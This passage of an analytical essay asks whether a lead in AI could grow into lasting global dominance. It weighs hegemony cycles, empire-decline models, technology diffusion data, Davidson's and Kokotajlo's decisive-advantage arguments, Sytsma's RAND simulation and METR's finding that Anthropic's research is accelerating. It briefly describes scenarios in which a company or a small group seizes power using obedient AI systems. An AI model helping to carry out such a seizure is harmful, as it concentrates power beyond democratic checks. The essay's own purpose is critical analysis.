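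Goldstein chose Wallerstein's dates over Modelski's, mainly because of the wars. Three in the last five centuries stand out for their battle deaths, with about 2.1 million in 1618–48, 2.5 million in 1793–1815 and 21 million in 1914–45. No other war passed 1.2 million. Each of these three ended with a settlement that rearranged relations between the great powers, and the highest peaks of inflation came at about the same times. Goldstein also points out that Modelski finds only three changes of leader since the sixteenth century, if Britain counts once.

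These are good reasons, but they leave room for choice. Goldstein cites the political scientist Charles Doran, who listed four wars as attempts to dominate Europe, including the War of the Spanish Succession, which ended in 1713. Goldstein sets that war aside because Doran judged its peace treaty a failure, and the other three then match Wallerstein's. A historian who kept it would have a list closer to Modelski's. Maddison's handovers, in the 1780s and around 1890, also came some thirty and fifty-five years before the settlements they are supposed to match. Goldstein did not calculate anything from these dates, and called hegemony cycles "completely inaccessible to quantitative statistical analysis".

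### Cases that never made the list

All these lists include only winners. Estimating how often a promising leader becomes hegemonic also requires the losers, and nobody kept a list of them as they appeared. Wallerstein names two contenders to succeed each hegemon, but he identified England and France, and the United States and Germany, long after England and the United States had won. The only pair he named in advance was Japan and western Europe, and neither has become hegemonic so far.

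Boswell offers a more useful comparison. Five times since 1500, a country has had both the dominant navy and the largest share of the most important new industries. The Dutch, nineteenth-century Britain and the United States went on to become hegemons, but Portugal in 1517–41 and Britain in 1714–39 did not. The success rate is three in five, or four in seven by Laplace's rule. This is about the best estimate the historical record provides of the chance that a country already leading in new technology will achieve hegemony. But five cases are very few, and the other lists would probably divide the cases differently.

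The modern European system may be an unusual case. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected studies of ancient and non-European systems of states, from Assyria to China and the Americas. They concluded that much of what people believe about the balance of power "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". In China, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC, and Rome absorbed the states around the Mediterranean. Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so more European cases cannot show that it holds anywhere else.

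Adding Qin and Rome to the three modern hegemonies gives two successes in five cases, from which Laplace's rule gives a 3 in 7 chance that a leading state takes over its whole system. That figure is as arbitrary as 1 in 5, since I could add more failures as easily as successes. But it shows how much the comforting count of zero successes in the modern cases depends on starting in Europe after 1500. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, doubt even that zero. They write that a single empire without serious rivals sometimes dominated earlier systems, and that the modern system had nothing like it until 1989, when the United States became the only superpower. None of these empires lasted forever, but outsiders brought some of them down, and an empire that covered the whole world would have no outsiders.

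The cases are also connected, since Dutch money helped to build up Britain and British money helped to build up the United States. Statistical methods that assume independent cases therefore make the sample look more informative than it is. The same problem affects Bostrom's technology races and the six leads in the first table, the last three of which all belong to the United States.

Scholars also defined hegemony after they knew what had happened. In 1979 Hopkins and Wallerstein counted Habsburg Spain as the first hegemon, but by 1983 Wallerstein had dropped it. O'Brien would drop Britain too. There are arguments for each decision, but a definition that scholars adjust until it picks out the right countries cannot provide independent evidence about how such countries behave. A fair test would fix the definition first and apply it to every large state in every century, and nobody has done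 this.

### Twenty-nine empires and an end date

A broader category can get around the small sample. In *American hegemony at a critical juncture, lessons from history's great powers*, Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues (2025) studied 29 empires since 600 BC that each held at least 1.2 million square miles, about 2 per cent of the world's land. They recorded when each empire began, when its territory was largest and when it ended. They fitted a smooth curve to each empire's growth and decline, put the curves on a common time scale and averaged them.

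To apply the averages, they date the start of American power to the Spanish–American War of 1898 and its turning point to 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks and of China's entry into the World Trade Organization. They project that American influence will return to its 1898 level in 2032, 2067 or 2122, depending on which empires they average. They consider the first two dates the most relevant.

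The curves contribute very little to these dates. Each one is 2001 plus the average time that a group of empires took to fall.

| Group of empires | Average rise | Average fall | 2001 plus the fall | 1945 plus the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six industrial-age empires | 174 years | 31 years | 2032 | 1976 |
| Six largest empires | 170 years | 66 years | 2067 | 2011 |
| All 29 | 118 years | 121 years | 2122 | 2066 |

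The result therefore depends on using 2001 as the American turning point, which is a strange choice. Patel and colleagues date each empire's turning point to the year of its greatest extent. For the United States, they use its share of world output, which on their own chart peaked at around 40 per cent after the Second World War and had fallen to 32 per cent by 2001. By the rule they use for the empires, the American peak came around 1945. The last column gives the dates that follow from that earlier peak, and two of the three have already passed.

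The projections are also sensitive to single cases. Dating the end of the Spanish Empire to 1898 instead of 1836 moves the first two dates to 2042 and 2077. Spain is one of six empires in each group, so a 62-year change in its end date shifts each group's average by about ten years. Patel and colleagues found that moving the peak year by 10 per cent could bring the American date forward by up to 24 years. They acknowledge that land is a poor measure of modern power and that their model cannot predict sudden shocks.

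They also looked for signs of decline by searching histories of eight fallen empires for words such as "decline" and "collapse". From these they drew up 13 markers, including overextension, debt and the loss of allies, all of which apply to the United States to some degree. But they did not check how many of these markers the same empires showed while they were growing. Before 1815, Britain fought expensive wars, ran up debts and lost the American colonies, yet its power had not peaked. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the markers predict decline or merely describe large states.

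Because the sample includes only empires with an end date, it also guarantees part of the conclusion, that the United States will have one too.

### How long new technologies take to spread

Economists have much better data on how long technologies take to reach other countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates 42 years, from 25 technologies in 139 countries. Wallerstein's hegemonies also lasted 42 years on average, but this is a coincidence, since hegemony and adoption lags measure different things.

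Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the same method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. For many countries nobody recorded when the first telephone or steamship arrived, so the method infers the date from the shape of later growth. In simplified form, the amount of a technology in use, on a logarithmic scale, follows

a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

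where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. How far a country's curve has flattened therefore shows how long ago the technology arrived, while a, the height of the curve, shows how heavily the country uses it.

The lag varied widely by technology. It was 117 years for cotton spindles, 51 for the telephone, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation mobile networks. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag shortens by about 1 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented. The trend is probably real, but the method exaggerates it because the average leaves out countries that a technology has not yet reached. For a technology invented in 2009, the longest lag that could be observed by 2023 was 14 years. Unfinished cases distort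 the average length of a hegemony in much the same way. Only 57 per cent of the lag estimates passed the tests for plausibility and precision.

Even an accurate average of how long technologies take to spread would be the wrong number for judging how soon a leader might be overtaken, because the leader's nearest rival is seldom a typical country. Spindles took 117 years to reach a typical country in the sample, but only nineteen to reach Slater's mill in Rhode Island.

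Use and capability can also spread at very different speeds. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports in its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. Almost none of those countries could have built it. WIPO also measures how quickly inventors in one country build on new combinations of techniques from another. Americans reuse 70 per cent of those from China within five years, while the Chinese reuse less than 5 per cent of those from the United States. China's AI developers are months behind, but a forecast based on the 5 per cent figure would have put them many years behind. Patents are probably a poor record of what programmers learn from published models.

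Adoption lags are the right data for Jeffrey Ding's question of which economy will gain most from AI, especially alongside Fink and colleagues' finding that developing countries use a typical technology about half as intensively as rich ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* puts the average speed of catching up at 4 per cent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. Countries have caught up three times as fast with technologies developed since 1925 as with older ones.

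The record since 2023 is a better guide than the older cases to when a strong rival will match the best AI model. It contains many releases by the same competitors under roughly the same conditions, and its estimate of the lag between the leader and its rivals is far more precise than any estimate for hegemonies. But it covers less than four years, and it would stop being a guide if AI began to speed up its own development much more for the leader than for its followers. The hegemonies are relevant only to the broader question of how long a country can dominate the world economy, and they support at most a range from a few decades to a couple of centuries.

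## Whether an AI lead could grow instead of eroding

Followers have usually grown faster than leaders, because copying a technique costs less than inventing it. Some researchers think advanced AI could reverse this. The leading country would then grow faster because of its lead, and the lead would widen every year even without a war.

### Growth that depends on size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that an AI lead could grow instead of eroding, though he calls the argument speculative. He asks whether a country could reach Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI.

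Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so a country with eight times Britain's output would keep that ratio. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do all mental work and, with robots, all physical work. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could build more chips and robots, which would produce the output needed to build still more. He concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

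The simplest version makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If Y is output and k is a constant, the growth rate is kY, so output rises by kY² a year. It follows that 1/Y falls by k every year, and an economy that starts at Y₀ has

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose k is 0.05, the leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1.0. The leader initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the follower at 5 per cent.

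| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite after about 16.7 years. No real economy could do that, so the equation can hold only until growth reaches some physical limit. Davidson thinks one country could come to dominate without infinite output if economies eventually doubled every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that they could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

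The follower in this example reaches every level of output, whether 3 or 12, exactly three years and four months after the leader. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's still explodes, because output multiplies by a larger and larger factor over that period. A steady lag in months, like the one between Chinese and American AI models, therefore doesn't prove that a lead is harmless.

### Trade, chips and copying

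One of Davidson's four objections to his own argument is that a country's growth depends on the size of the whole group it trades with. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it kept that share and stopped trading, the countries producing the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone.

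Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output. He writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent cannot grow eightfold, so the factor has to apply to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, which is now about one to three. Eightfold looks too high. Angus Maddison's estimates give Britain about 3 per cent of world output in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, and a threefold rise would leave the United States at almost exactly half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc has a much easier start than a single country.

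No country can make everything it needs. Different countries perform different steps in making advanced chips, and an America cut off from the Dutch firm ASML would have to rediscover how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of world output would then stay the same, and the leader would still be on course to outgrow the others. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that kept it ahead. If economies were doubling every year, a short setback might seem acceptable, though perhaps not to a government whose voters had just lost two-thirds of their income.

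Davidson is most convinced by the objection that others can copy the leader's technology. OpenAI made its first reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Customers can distil a model they pay to use, and they can take a robot apart to see how it works.

Selling AI abroad would also strengthen other countries' industry. Mental work would be abundant in the United States, but most of the world's workers, factories and machines are elsewhere. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to make better robots in German factories. If several American companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the gains. The first self-replicating robots would then be mostly outside the United States and would build the next generation there.

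To stop AI from spreading abroad, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales and accept that both the American and world economies would be smaller, in return for a larger American share. British machine-makers fought a much milder export ban for decades, and American AI companies could also argue that Chinese rivals would take their customers. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power in the United States and using obedient AI systems to run the government. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

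The remaining objection is that if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

A country that outgrew the rest of the world might still lose its lead, because others could slowly catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

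### A single company

An appendix applies the argument to one company, which would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, giving it nearly all the world's mental labour. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) before another company caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build capital that builds more capital.

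Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubled every month, the company would end with $512 trillion and pass the rest of the world. If it doubled every month and a half, the company would have only $64 trillion. Davidson estimates that just after AGI the capital would double once a year, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion.

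He would therefore bet against the company, though he finds the idea "strikingly plausible". He later added that he should have assumed the more capable AI that might exist after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software. On that assumption, he thinks fast enough doubling is more likely.

A company's managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival, which gives it an advantage over a country. But the company would first need a monopoly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed almost level with each other. Its factories would also be on some government's territory. Davidson expects that government to have strong national security reasons to intervene, as the British state did with the East India Company, which had its own army.

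### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Davidson's company needs a sudden burst of progress, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress could be enough. He assumed that AI would change the world as the industrial revolution did, but ten to a hundred times faster. He also judged that, at several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For instance, iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the pace he assumed for AI, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as those thirty years.

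Kokotajlo expected the leading project to lengthen its lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Every project could use the public discoveries, but only the leader could also use its own secret ones, so it would stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Britain had tried and failed to keep its machines to itself, but Kokotajlo thought an AI company would do better because far more leaks from a whole economy than from one project. He put the chance that some project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

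Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), writing, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. With the same number of secret ideas, its lead shrinks to less than four months.

He compared two projects to identical cars that speed up one after the other on the way to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the end. This represents the case in which every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, and the same thing happens in Davidson's equation. If nine-tenths of the leader's progress instead comes from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between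 them then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of months could be decisive at such speeds, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start would probably have enough. The evidence for the first claim is mostly about battles, but a fleet that can sink every other fleet cannot govern a continent, and American officers in 1949 did not expect even a nuclear monopoly to end a war with the Soviet Union. Still, his correction gives a useful test for any AI lead, which is how much of the leader's progress comes from things that nobody else can use.

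### Sytsma's two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of the American research institute RAND, combines copying and self-reinforcement in one model. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc. These are the gaps in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely they use AI (Δz), and in the hardware available to run it (Δh). A gap of zero means that the two are level, and each increase of 0.69 doubles the leader's advantage. The gap in income per person (Δy) depends on these three gaps and on differences in ordinary capital.

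The gaps change each year at these rates:

Technology: φ + λx·Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Deployment: ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

Hardware: ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. When λx is −0.14, copying halves a technology gap in about five years, and when λx is positive, the gap widens on its own. The remaining terms describe how the gaps affect one another. The leader learns to improve AI by using it (β), better AI spreads more widely (ρ), a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

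One way a lead can grow is through an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the work of improving AI, so λx is positive. Another is what Sytsma calls the development flywheel. Rivals still narrow the technology gap by copying, but use improves the technology and better technology increases use faster than they can catch up. This happens when βρ, the product of the strengths of these two effects, is greater than λx·λz. If the gaps in technology and use would each shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own, β and ρ need only be a little above 0.2 each.

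With the hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on computing power, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. If capital moves quickly, this happens when βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader, although one might expect it to slow the leader down.

Sytsma had little or no evidence for several of these numbers, so he drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, each run covering twenty years. He counted how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. For that, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

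| Length of head start | Reached a hundredfold gap, capital adjusts quickly | Reached a hundredfold gap, capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Only about a fifth of the runs returned towards equality, but in many of the others the final gap was small. Runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap ended with the leader only about 30 per cent richer on average.

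In Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion take only three years.

### How much of the result is in the ranges

The figure of 40 to 60 per cent depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx and is not a probability. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had a positive λx, and therefore an intelligence explosion, from the start. Within his ranges, a positive λx makes the gap diverge whatever the other parameters are.

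About 78 per cent of the runs that started with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap (1,942 runs), compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of the other 1,500 or so (82 runs). Nearly all of those 82 got there through the hardware moat. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion one chance in ten, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent.

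The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on rough guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, then assumes that automated research would make this four times faster, that half of the gain matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of that stays with the leader. The last assumption presupposes much of what the model is meant to investigate. The result, 0.53, is also how much the gap would widen in a year, whereas λx is a rate per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

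In his main model, Sytsma assumes that AI can replace all human labour, so a leader can expand its workforce without limit. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and lets humans keep some tasks that AI does less well. The gap can still grow, but while people matter to production, each additional AI worker adds less, which weakens the feedback. He also acknowledges, but does not test, his assumption that the AI is reliable and stays under its owners' control.

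The model has only two economies, which leaves out much of the history. The Dutch lost their position to several neighbours at once, and coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. A third country could sell the follower chips, join it in a trading bloc, or become the next leader itself. The two blocs also do not trade goods with each other, so the model cannot represent Davidson's German factories.

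Another simplification favours divergence by keeping the rate of catching up the same however large the gap becomes. Copying may well get easier as there is more to copy, so a constant rate is hardest to believe for a hundredfold gap. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, gaps would grow in fewer cases, and those that would have grown endlessly would level off at a large size.

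### Stopping the leader

Sytsma also asked what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In the more effective of his two policies, the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. At full strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. The other policy, limiting the leader's sales in other countries, prevented it in 19 per cent and under 1 per cent respectively.

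Acting earlier helped most against an intelligence explosion, where the strong policy prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began early. Sytsma concludes that a weak policy adopted early does better than a strong one adopted late. This holds less well for the slower routes, where the policy's strength also mattered a great deal. With the same starting point, the weak policy prevented 30 per cent of the hundredfold gaps on those routes and the strong one 93 per cent.

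It is also hard to see how a follower would carry out the policy. Today the leader, the United States, restricts China's access to chips. China has far less power over American research, and it would have to recognise the danger while the gap was still small.

### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

On these numbers, the most important question is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

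*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the present speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the reason, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

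The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR offers two explanations for the drop. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Others have drawn strong conclusions from the report. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when AI progress reaches twice its fastest earlier sustained pace and automated research plausibly explains the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounded, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential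 RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, so it may have missed one.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor without human help. But the company warned that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It said that Claude could already handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

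In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments, and the best of them achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

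These findings can all be true, because much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing training systems, and AI can make that work much faster without having a new idea. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. It followed a kind of procedure that people had already worked out. If humans still have to supply the new methods, their ideas will eventually limit the pace of progress, though perhaps only after it has become several times faster.

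### A speed-up for the leader alone

Faster progress at the frontier lengthens a lead in months only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. On Epoch AI's index, a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points when the frontier rises 14 points a year. If the frontier rose 28 points a year and the follower sped up just as much, it would still be seven months behind but would trail by 16 points. If it instead stayed 8 points behind, its lag would fall to three and a half months.

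So far the leaders have shared much of the AI that speeds up their research, because they sell it. A Chinese laboratory can speed up its own research with any strong coding model it can use, American or Chinese. A leader that wanted to keep this benefit to itself would have to stop selling its best models, as it would to prevent distillation, or accept having it only for the few months before each model's release.

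Anthropic is already keeping some of its methods private. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo expected a leading project to do this. The secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the company's progress its rivals could reproduce.

### Organisations as the limit

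In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. The difference between METR's finding and Epoch AI's is consistent with such a gap.

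If they are right, an AI lead can grow only slowly through its effects on the wider economy. A company has to rearrange its work, train its staff and decide who is responsible when a system fails before better AI raises its output. During that delay, the leader earns less extra income to spend on hardware and learns less from use, and the follower has longer to copy. A lead could still last if one country's organisations adapted much faster than another's, which is close to Jeffrey Ding's view of how nations pull ahead.

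The argument that organisations are slow to adopt AI is weaker against an intelligence explosion. AI laboratories are small, have plenty of computing power and are eager to reorganise around their own products, so they face fewer obstacles than a hospital or a ministry. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. A few laboratories could therefore pull far ahead in research while their country's lead in production, the kind of lead that made Britain and the United States hegemons, grew only as fast as its factories and offices could change.
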